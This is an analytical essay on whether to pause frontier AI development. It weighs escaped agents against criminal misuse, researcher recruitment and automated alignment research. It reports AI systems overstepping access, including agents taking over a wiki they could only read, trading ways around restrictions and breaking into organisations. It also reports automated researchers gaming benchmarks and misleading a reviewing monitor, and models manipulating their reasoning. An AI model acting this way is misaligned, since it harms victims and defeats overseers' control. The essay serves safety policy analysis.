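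The AI's great advantage is that it can grow by copying itself instead of recruiting. A gang has to find people it can trust, and any of them might go to the police. Copies of a model seem to cooperate readily. Franzen describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki to which they were supposed to have read-only access. They left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities, trading answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions. But identical copies share weaknesses, so a defence that works against one may work against all of them.

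Agents also work faster than people, which matters most when defenders are slow to notice them, as they were in July. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm could cause serious disruption with thousands of decisions that were "good enough". Defenders can use AI too. In his second essay, Amodei expects the same systems to be among the best tools for stopping AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

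The threat of prison restrains many criminals but would probably not deter an AI. It doesn't restrain every human group either. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but it can't try them while they stay in Russia. An AI that depended on rented chips and a working internet might avoid destroying them because it needed them to survive, much as a ransomware gang needs its victims to stay in business long enough to pay. But this would restrain only an AI that cared about its survival and planned ahead, and the Hugging Face agents seem to have cared mostly about their score on a test.

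### Criminals with the same model

The comparison so far has been with human groups as they are today, but criminals can also use a model if its developer sells it or publishes its weights. Sabin reports that in September Google and Anthropic described new cases of hackers, some working for governments and others for money, who used groups of agents to automate their attacks. Some malicious users switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. Researchers at the security firm Calif have used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

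In January 2026, Amodei also warned that terrorists could use AI to design biological agents, according to Newser's summary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as predicting casualties "potentially in the millions or more". A group like Aum would have the buildings, equipment and people that an escaped AI lacks, and the model could supply some of the expertise that Aum didn't have. Its advice wouldn't solve every practical problem, but for biological weapons, a group like this using the model seems more dangerous than the same model acting alone.

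Anterola and colleagues offer a way to compare misuse under different release conditions. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that people would do without AI, add up the results, and multiply by a factor s, which depends on who can use the model. Public access through the developer's servers has an s of 1. Restricted access has a lower value, and open weights can have a higher one because users can remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues describe the values they use as illustrative.

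Suppose public access to a new model would raise the cost of global cybercrime by 20%, or $100 billion a year. If s were 0.1 for restricted access and 2 for open weights, the increases would be $10 billion and $200 billion. All three amounts are larger than the $3 billion in damage expected from an escape, excluding the worst outcomes. A government that cared only about ordinary damage would therefore worry more about who can use the model than about whether it escapes.

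It isn't obvious whether an escaped AI should be compared with today's criminals or with criminals who have the same model. Under the second comparison, the more harm criminals do with a released model, the less an escaped copy adds, so a developer could make its model look acceptable by releasing it widely. A government deciding whether to halt the industry should therefore fix the baseline at a particular year, for the same reason that a trigger based on the trend needs a fixed baseline. Comparing with criminals who have the same model makes more sense for a company deciding whether to pause alone, because its pause will prevent less harm if criminals will soon have an equally capable open model anyway.

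### A pause on training or a limit on release

Misuse by outsiders is mainly a reason to limit release. In the illustration above, moving from public to restricted access avoids $90 billion of damage a year without stopping any training. OpenAI already restricts access to Astra's full hacking capabilities.

If open models catch up in four months, restricting access avoids only about $30 billion of damage before criminals have something equally capable. The delay would still be useful if software companies used the restricted model to find and fix flaws in the meantime. Another participant in the expert survey noted that hacking a company and stealing its model costs much less than training one. Limiting release doesn't prevent theft, so a company with poor security has a reason not to train a dangerous model at all.

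Limiting release also wouldn't prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, so a pause justified by the risk that a few escapes might be irreversible would need to cover training, or at least testing and internal use.

Some cases combine misuse and escape. A criminal could steal a model and set it loose to earn money and copy itself, which is one reason the 2023 paper didn't require a model to be able to steal its own weights. The three-part test excludes misuse, but soon nobody, including the thief, would control the released AI. Governments would have to deal with it as if it had escaped by itself. A company can make this less likely by protecting its weights better, without waiting for an agreement to pause.

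## Whether rapid progress draws people into safety research

The three-part test lets developers continue if adequate safeguards are ready, and building those safeguards takes researchers. According to the recruiting argument against an early pause, rapid progress draws more people into safety research. Striking new models make the risks of AI visible to engineers and scientists who had ignored them, and give them something to experiment on. The models also attract public attention, which brings in money for research posts. On this argument, a pause would reduce the number of technically trained people who move into the field.

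A pause wouldn't stop everything that draws people into safety research. Researchers could still experiment on existing models, and donors could still fund jobs. The argument that a pause would reduce recruitment therefore depends on whether people need a steady supply of new models to become interested, and on whether anything else would draw them in during a pause.

### Aaronson's year at OpenAI

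Scott Aaronson's move from quantum computing to AI safety fits the argument well. He had known the people who worry about AI catastrophe since about 2006 but kept his distance from their work for more than 15 years. As he told Filan, he saw no reason machines couldn't become much smarter than people. But he thought scientists needed either a clear mathematical theory or experiments to show them when they were wrong, and for decades AI alignment had neither.

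In the spring of 2022 OpenAI, whose staff had read Scott Aaronson's blog, invited him to spend a year on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He was sceptical, since he had studied AI for only a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000. He accepted partly because GPT and the image generator DALL·E had impressed him. He also thought AI safety had finally become an empirical subject, because people were going to misuse these models and researchers could find out which countermeasures worked. One of his projects was watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that people can tell a machine wrote it.

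His case includes most of the chain. The models impressed him and made experiments possible, and a well-funded company offered him a job. The models mattered to him mainly because they made the problem easier to work on. Fear was a smaller factor, because he didn't think GPT was about to destroy the world.

The timing supports the argument less well. OpenAI approached him months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If all training had stopped in spring 2022, he would still have had GPT and DALL·E to study. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models, including some that have broken into real organisations.

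Aaronson's case shows that rapid progress can draw someone into safety research, but not how often it does. A physicist who was just as impressed by GPT but joined a team making models more capable, or stayed in physics, would be unlikely to appear on a podcast about AI safety. Aaronson was also a well-known professor whom a company sought out, whereas most people entering the field are junior and have to apply.

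### Applications, places and researchers

MATS, a training programme in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a research project. Its first full-scale programme took applications months before ChatGPT appeared and had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

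Interest in MATS grew much faster than the number of places. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, said in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Dividing the number of fellows by these rates gives a rough number of applications.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to the MATS summer programme, implied by the acceptance rate | about 94 | about 2,300 | 24 times |
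| MATS summer fellows | 31 | 98 | 3 times |
| People working full time on technical AI safety | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from estimating the staff of known safety organisations, so it misses many Chinese groups and university researchers who do relevant work under another name. Such estimates can change a lot when checked. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* re-examined its count of people in policy and other non-technical work and cut it from 93 to about 55.

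In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says that applications from prospective fellows grow by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from mentors by 2.2, while the number of researchers who end up in safety work grows by only 1.25. At that rate, fellow applications would grow about sixfold in three years, well short of the 24-fold increase in the table, so he may be measuring a different period. By either figure, far more people want to enter the field than it takes in.

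This weakens the recruiting argument considerably. Suppose a pause had halved applications to MATS in 2025. The programme would still have had about 1,150 applicants for 98 places, and could have filled them all by accepting 8.5% of applicants. It would have lost some good candidates, but how much that mattered would depend on how much better the people who stayed away were than those who took their places.

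Posts remain scarce after training. Fellowships in AI safety research should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four times the number of people who worked full time in the technical field the year before. Some graduates will attend more than one programme, but there still aren't enough jobs for all of them. Employers have few experienced researchers free to supervise beginners, so they look for people who can already work alone. More interested students would do little to relieve the shortage of experienced researchers for at least several years.

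Kidd proposes encouraging more people to found organisations, which would create jobs. He admits to a conflict of interest, since he founded one himself. One critic replied that the large existing organisations could already absorb plenty of talent. Another, who helped recruit for MIRI between 2018 and 2020, warned that people who are persuaded quickly may do something quite different from what the recruiter hoped.

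### What kind of people the excitement brings in

People who know MATS well disagree about whether its fellows have got better or worse. One critic thought the typical participant had become a weaker contributor to the field with each recent cohort, and that half of them couldn't really explain by the end of a programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, programming test scores and success in finding jobs had all improved.

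Both could be right, since someone can be an excellent programmer without having thought much about how AI might cause a catastrophe. A person who attended the fourth and eighth programmes remembered more people in the fourth who were impressive, but also more who were very incompetent. He agreed that some of the later fellows were not particularly concerned about extinction, though he thought most were very worried.

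Another participant in the discussion suggested that the change occurred because the first programmes could choose from people who had cared about AI safety for years but had never had such an opportunity. Once those people had attended, MATS had to draw on newcomers. If so, the latest models may be bringing in people who are technically stronger than earlier recruits but less committed to safety, and who might be more willing to leave for other work in AI.

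Prestige could make this worse. When thousands of people apply for a hundred places, admission becomes an achievement in itself, and some applicants will learn to say what selectors want to hear. A rise in applications is therefore poor evidence that more people want to make AI safer.

### Growth before ChatGPT

The number of people in technical safety work rose slowly from 2010 to 2020 and then began to climb quickly, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. If famous models were the main reason people entered the field, growth should have sped up after ChatGPT, but the evidence that it did is weak.

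The founding dates of research groups fit this pattern. Of the 69 technical safety groups in the 2025 estimate, five started between 2018 and 2020, 23 in 2021 and 2022, and 25 in 2023 and 2024. Some are only a professor and a few students, and groups that failed early may be missing, but the big increase came in 2021 and 2022.

It is also unclear whether the number of researchers grew faster than expected. A curve fitted in 2022 predicted 484 people in technical safety work by 2025. Applying the 28% yearly growth rate estimated at around the same time to the 300 people then in the field gives about 630. The 2025 estimate was 620, which is well above the first projection but close to the second. Policy and governance work did seem to grow faster from around 2023, though its growth since 2010 also fits a straight line fairly well.

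New models can still attract people to safety research. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and specialists could see what it implied long before the public did. Aaronson's move is an example. But if specialists respond to models that most of the public has never heard of, the field may not need a dramatic public release every few months to recruit them.

Funding is another possible cause. A participant in the discussion of Kidd's post argued that greatly expanding the field outside AI companies would require support from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. If so, its decisions could speed up or slow down recruitment regardless of progress in AI. Funding isn't entirely separate from that progress, though, because donors also notice new models and may give more as a result. During a pause, donors might lose interest, or they might decide it was the best time to fund safety research.

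Nobody has separated these effects. It might help if the programmes published their application numbers, so that the weeks after a major release could be compared with quieter months. For now, any estimate of the likely loss is a guess. If the technical field kept growing by 25% a year after 2025, it had about 750 people by autumn 2026. A six-month pause that halved its growth would leave it with about 40 fewer people than if there were no pause, and one that stopped growth altogether would leave it with about 90 fewer.

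### The same excitement recruits capability researchers

For every programmer who takes up safety work because of new models, several others may start building better ones. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, helping to make AI more capable during most of the boom that followed ChatGPT. He resigned in September 2026 because he thought the companies were acting irresponsibly.

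Attempts to recruit people for safety research can also lead them into capability research. A critic who had worked on MIRI's recruitment said his clearest effect was on a workshop participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it after they talked. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capability research at OpenAI. The critic still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

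MATS says that 80% of the people who attended before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If so, about one in five did something else, and some of them presumably work on capability. The line between safety and capability work isn't always clear. Some start-ups, for example, sell AI companies training environments that are loosely related to safety. In the discussion of Kidd's post, one participant considered this a poor use of talent, while another argued that it was still worthwhile because teaching models to lie less and respect security limits reduces the risk.

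AI companies rarely publish how many people they employ to make models more capable, so it is hard to tell whether safety or capability research is growing faster. Suppose there are 600 safety researchers, with their number growing by 25% a year, and 10,000 capability researchers, with theirs growing by 40%. Only the safety figures are based on any evidence. After three years there would be about 1,170 safety researchers and 27,400 capability researchers. The number of safety researchers would have nearly doubled, but there would be 23 capability researchers for each one, up from 17. Growth in safety research therefore doesn't by itself show that it is keeping up with capability research.

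Capability researchers could still be useful recruits later. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the July petition on pacing AI had 1,224 signatories. That is about twice the number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025. Some signatories may not think AI is an urgent danger, but their support suggests that many people with the relevant skills would be open to safety work if their employers gave them the chance.

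### Warnings and restraint

Warnings can attract people to safety research without any new model. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been working on safety for almost a decade. Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger began long before anyone could make money from language models. Aaronson, by contrast, had heard the warnings for years and moved into the field only when he saw something useful he could do. Warnings may prepare people to enter the field but not be enough by themselves.

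Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. It would be useful to know whether applications to safety programmes rose that month.

A developer's restraint may also attract people. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. A pause is a very visible responsible practice, so it might also help a company recruit.

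thezvi likes this dynamic but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a responsible practice because they think it will please the company. Other companies could then get an exaggerated idea of how much applicants care.

Amodei's evidence also comes from recruits choosing between offers from several AI companies, rather than from people deciding whether to enter safety research. Some of the recruits would make Anthropic's models more capable, and those who would have worked on safety elsewhere didn't add to the world's total of safety researchers. If every company paused at once, none would look more responsible than the others. A general pause could still attract people by showing that governments and companies took the danger seriously, but we can't estimate how many from his experience of recruitment.

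### Researchers who left over the pace

Rapid progress can also drive people out. In September 2026, two researchers publicly explained why they had left Anthropic. Both thought the companies were racing too fast.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before he owned any of the shares he had been promised. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because people in a race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He thought that even a temporary pause on improving capability might be necessary. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

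Joe Benton's departure bears more directly on recruiting because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. He left about two weeks before he published his reasons on 11 September, and was about to join METR. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He says many safety researchers at these companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace, instead of letting it accelerate, could be a win.

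Benton's move from Anthropic to METR didn't reduce the number of safety researchers. He expects to do more good outside the companies, since the public can't see what is happening inside them and is unlikely to support restraint until it can. However, outside researchers usually have less access to the newest models. Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, so his resignation didn't shrink the field and might eventually add someone to it.

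*Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) places the two resignations in a growing list of prominent departures over safety, governance and the direction of AI. Prominent departures are a poor guide to how many people leave in total. The field has been gaining about 100 people a year, so it would take dozens of unpublicized departures a year to offset much of that growth. The resignations are better evidence about morale. If experienced people are becoming less willing to work inside the companies, faster progress could bring in beginners while driving away the people who might have supervised them.

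### Staff moved during the slowdowns

A pause may free people already in the industry to do safety work. In August 2026, after disclosing that its models had broken into real organisations, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the end of November, when it announced the delay to its next pretraining run, it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects. It planned to move more than 100 others.

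Technical safety research is a small field. The 150 engineers who moved in August outnumber the people it has added in an average recent year, and no training programme could have produced that many in a month.

But a product engineer doesn't become an alignment researcher just by changing teams. Someone who has spent years keeping a service running may be very good at closing security holes, which Anthropic needed people to do. Finding out whether a model has hidden aims, or building a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, takes different training. MATS allows ten weeks for a fellow's first supervised project and offers some fellows an extension of at least six months. Anthropic's delay was for at least six weeks, and six weeks is barely long enough for an engineer to learn a new field.

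The value of these moves will depend on how long they last. If 100 people worked on safety for six weeks and then returned to their old jobs, they would contribute about 12 researcher-years, even if fully productive from the first day. If they stayed for a year, they would contribute 100. Anthropic could keep them there after it resumed pretraining, although pressure to release new products would give it a reason to move some of them back.

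It is also unclear how much the slowdown contributed to the moves. Incidents involving capable models led to the August move, so supporters of the recruiting argument could cite it as an example of visible danger bringing people into safety work. Product engineers also still have work when a pretraining run is delayed, because customers keep using the existing models. Anthropic could have moved the same people without delaying anything, but a company that has decided to wait loses less by moving them.

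## Whether the researchers gained are worth the time lost

A pause might slow recruitment, but it would also give existing safety researchers more time before a dangerous model arrives. Anyone who opposes an early pause because it might slow recruitment has to show that the lost recruits would have done more than existing researchers could do with the extra time. One way to compare the two is to count the researcher-years (one safety researcher working for one year) completed before AI reaches a dangerous level.

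### Researcher-years before the dangerous level

Let N be the number of safety researchers today, g the rate at which the field grows, and T the number of years until AI becomes dangerous if nobody pauses. By then, researchers will have completed

N × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

researcher-years. Start with the rough figure of 750 people in the technical field in autumn 2026, and suppose that the field grows at a continuous rate of 25% and that dangerous AI is three years away. The three years are only an assumption. Researchers would then complete about 3,350 researcher-years in time, and the field would have about 1,590 people at the end.

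Even if the field stops growing completely during a one-year pause, pausing today or just before the dangerous level is better than not pausing. A pause that starts today gives 750 people an extra year of work, and the field then grows as it would have anyway, only a year later. A pause that starts just before the dangerous level adds about 1,590 researcher-years, because the field will have more than doubled by then.

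A pause now would reduce the total only if it made the field shrink. About 20% of researchers, or 150 people, would have to leave over the year without being replaced, and growth would have to resume from the lower number. Less interest from newcomers probably wouldn't cause such a drop, since training programmes already turn away most applicants. Funding cuts could cause one if donors decided the pause had dealt with the danger.

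The field might also keep growing during the pause. If recruitment depends on funding and the supply of supervisors rather than on new models, the field gets four years of growth instead of three, and the total is about 5,150 researcher-years no matter when the pause comes.

The recruiting argument therefore favours a later pause over an early one. Someone who opposes every pause needs a different argument, such as the danger of an overhang or of falling behind a rival.

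### The risk of missing the later pause

People who wait for a better moment may never get their pause. If m is the chance that the later pause doesn't happen, it adds (1 − m) × 1,590 researcher-years on average. Pausing now adds more when

m > 1 − 750/1,590

or when m is above about 53%. The size of the field cancels out, so the result is the same for 750 researchers or 7,500.

That figure makes waiting look safer than it is, partly because it is based on the assumption that the field stops growing entirely during a pause. If the field grows at even half its usual rate during an early pause, the people who join can contribute for all the years that follow, while those who join during a late pause can contribute only until that pause ends.

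| Growth of the field during the pause | Researcher-years added by pausing now | Researcher-years added by pausing at the end | Chance of missing the later pause above which pausing now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | about 1,590 | 53% |
| Half the usual rate | about 1,250 | about 1,690 | 26% |
| The usual rate | about 1,800 | about 1,800 | 0% |

The time left may also be shorter than three years. If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic halved the time to the dangerous level while the field kept growing at 25%, a late pause would begin with only about 1,090 researchers. The 53% figure would then fall to 31%, even with no growth during the pause.

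The first extra researcher-years may also be more useful than later ones, because people tend to solve the easiest problems first. If every doubling of the total were equally valuable, the 53% would fall to 48%. An early pause also adds its 750 researcher-years before every later model, including any that turns out to be dangerous sooner than expected, which a late pause would do nothing to prepare people for.

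These figures assume that governments or companies would agree to pause now. If an immediate pause has a 10% chance of happening, a later one with a 4.7% chance would add as many researcher-years on average. A campaigner who thinks political support will grow quickly could therefore reasonably aim for the later pause, unless, as Grace suggests, a first pause would make a second more likely.

The chance of missing the later pause also depends on what rivals expect of one another. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

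When the rival is racing, your country has good reason to race too, because that lowers the risk and lets you shape what follows. But when the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to do whatever the other is doing. Governments that assume their rivals will race can cause the race they fear and miss a pause both sides would have preferred. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what its rival does.

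### Whether safety work needs newer models

The calculation counts every researcher-year equally, but researchers may learn much less from a year studying a weak model than from a year studying a strong one. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Safety researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they did theoretical work, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

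However, a pause wouldn't take away the models that researchers already have. In 2023, Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned than it was, which would have left little to learn from studying it further. That argument would be hard to make about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One reader also replied to her history that MIRI's failure shows that its approach didn't work, but doesn't show that the current one will. Training may teach a model to play a more pleasant character without changing what it is trying to do. If so, researchers might have models to experiment on and still make little progress on the main problem.

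Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations more reliably, improve alignment, learn what happens inside their models and test them more thoroughly. None of this has to wait for a stronger model, and Amodei opposes a pause for other reasons.

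Newer models may still make safety work more productive. Suppose a researcher-year at the end is worth k times as much as one today. Pausing now is then better only if the chance of missing the later pause is above

1 − 1/(2.12k)

again with no growth during the pause. If k is 2, the figure is 76%, and if k is 3, it is 84%. So the quality of the later work could matter more than the number of recruits. It is the main reason for a surgical pause, and it would apply even if the field never gained another researcher.

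But k may not be large, and it could be below 1. Pachocki has warned that models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, which makes reading it a less useful way to study them. Researchers may also have to spend more of their time keeping a stronger model contained. Some work, such as finding security holes in a company's systems, hardly depends on which model the company has just trained.

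Safety researchers can also get newer models without a general rush to build more. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets them use a new model for 14 days before it can be used for capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will take six more generations to reach the level he fears once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so even if all 750 safety researchers could use every new model, they would get only about 170 researcher-years of early access.

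### What automated safety researchers can do

Recruiting people matters less if AI systems can do the same research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic in August (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

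The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would therefore score 25%. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

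The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. In another test, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

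The comparison favored the agents. The people had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and learned from the results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the best method look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct, and that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

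A second experiment was closer to what AI companies would want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet was trying to improve that same score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

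### Where the automated researchers fall short

These results cover only problems that somebody already knows how to measure. If a new kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, in which case agents couldn't test hundreds of fixes at half an hour each.

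The agents also cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

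Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about honest mistakes. Much of alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers are hard for people to judge. Even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research, automated researchers could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then believe that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

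More researchers would help with these problems only if they could find new kinds of failure, design tests for them or spot errors in the agents' work. Researchers who would mainly adjust a training method until a known benchmark improves are becoming less valuable. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour to run each agent. At those rates, a company could run agents for about 75,000 hours for the cost of one person working 2,000 hours a year, though it would also have to pay for the chips the agents used to train their test models.

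The agents still depended on people's earlier work. Almost all their methods for reducing sycophancy built on one published approach. When Chen and colleagues skipped the initial review of earlier research, the score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. People who can invent a new approach or judge a difficult result may therefore become more valuable as automation improves, but another year of excitement about AI would mostly bring in beginners.

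### Why automated research still needs time

Automating safety research may not remove the need for a pause, even though thousands of agents could do years of work in a few weeks. Carlsmith considers this automation essential, since human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but he argues that it still matters how much time the agents have before the next dangerous step.

A simplified version of the earlier calculation shows why. Suppose the field has a fixed number of researchers, N, and AI makes both safety and capability research s times as fast. Safety researchers do s times as much work each year, but the dangerous level arrives in T/s years instead of T. The work they finish in time is

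s × N × T/s = N × T

which is the same as without AI. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, they finish less. Chen and colleagues think this could happen, because capability researchers can get useful feedback more easily.

A pause changes the result if it stops capability research but lets the safety agents keep working. Each year of such a pause adds s × N researcher-years. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a one-year pause adds ten times as much safety work as it would without AI. As automation improves, an extra year of pause therefore becomes more valuable and an extra recruit matters less, unless the recruit can direct or check the agents.

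Carlsmith also considers the risks people would face during a delay. He estimates that a person's average chance of dying in a given year is 0.75%, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects that reduction to be easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

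At the top of that range, the 750 researcher-years from a pause now would have to reduce the risk by one percentage point, or about 0.13 points per 100 researcher-years. A pause at the end would need a reduction of only about 0.06 points per 100, because more researchers would be working by then. Nobody has measured how much 100 researcher-years reduce the risk. Someone who thinks safety research is making almost no progress should doubt that either pause would be worthwhile, unless the extra time had some other use.

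### What a pause would have to allow

Governments would get these benefits only if their rules allowed safety research to continue. Carlsmith says automated researchers would need enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models. Some proposed limits would allow experiments like Anthropic's. In 30 minutes, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can do about 2 × 10¹⁸, far below the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval. Chips that can only run existing models would be more restrictive, because the agents could work on them but couldn't train models to test their ideas. For that, they would need access to the supervised sites that the hardwired pause would leave open.

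Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve alignment, so they would use a pause to develop ways of making people smarter. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Recruiting ordinary researchers for another year or two would make little difference to such a plan.

He thinks a large group of countries could probably enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, and he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research anyway. He doubts one pause would be enough, and would prefer a system that checks safety at every new level of capability.

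Under that system, someone would have to decide when developers could move to the next level. Within one country, companies could show their methods to a regulator that kept them secret from competitors. This would be harder between countries, because an American company might have to reveal its most sensitive methods to an international body with Chinese staff, and both governments would expect leaks. A secret project could then use the leaked methods to catch up, which would shorten the time the pause was supposed to provide.
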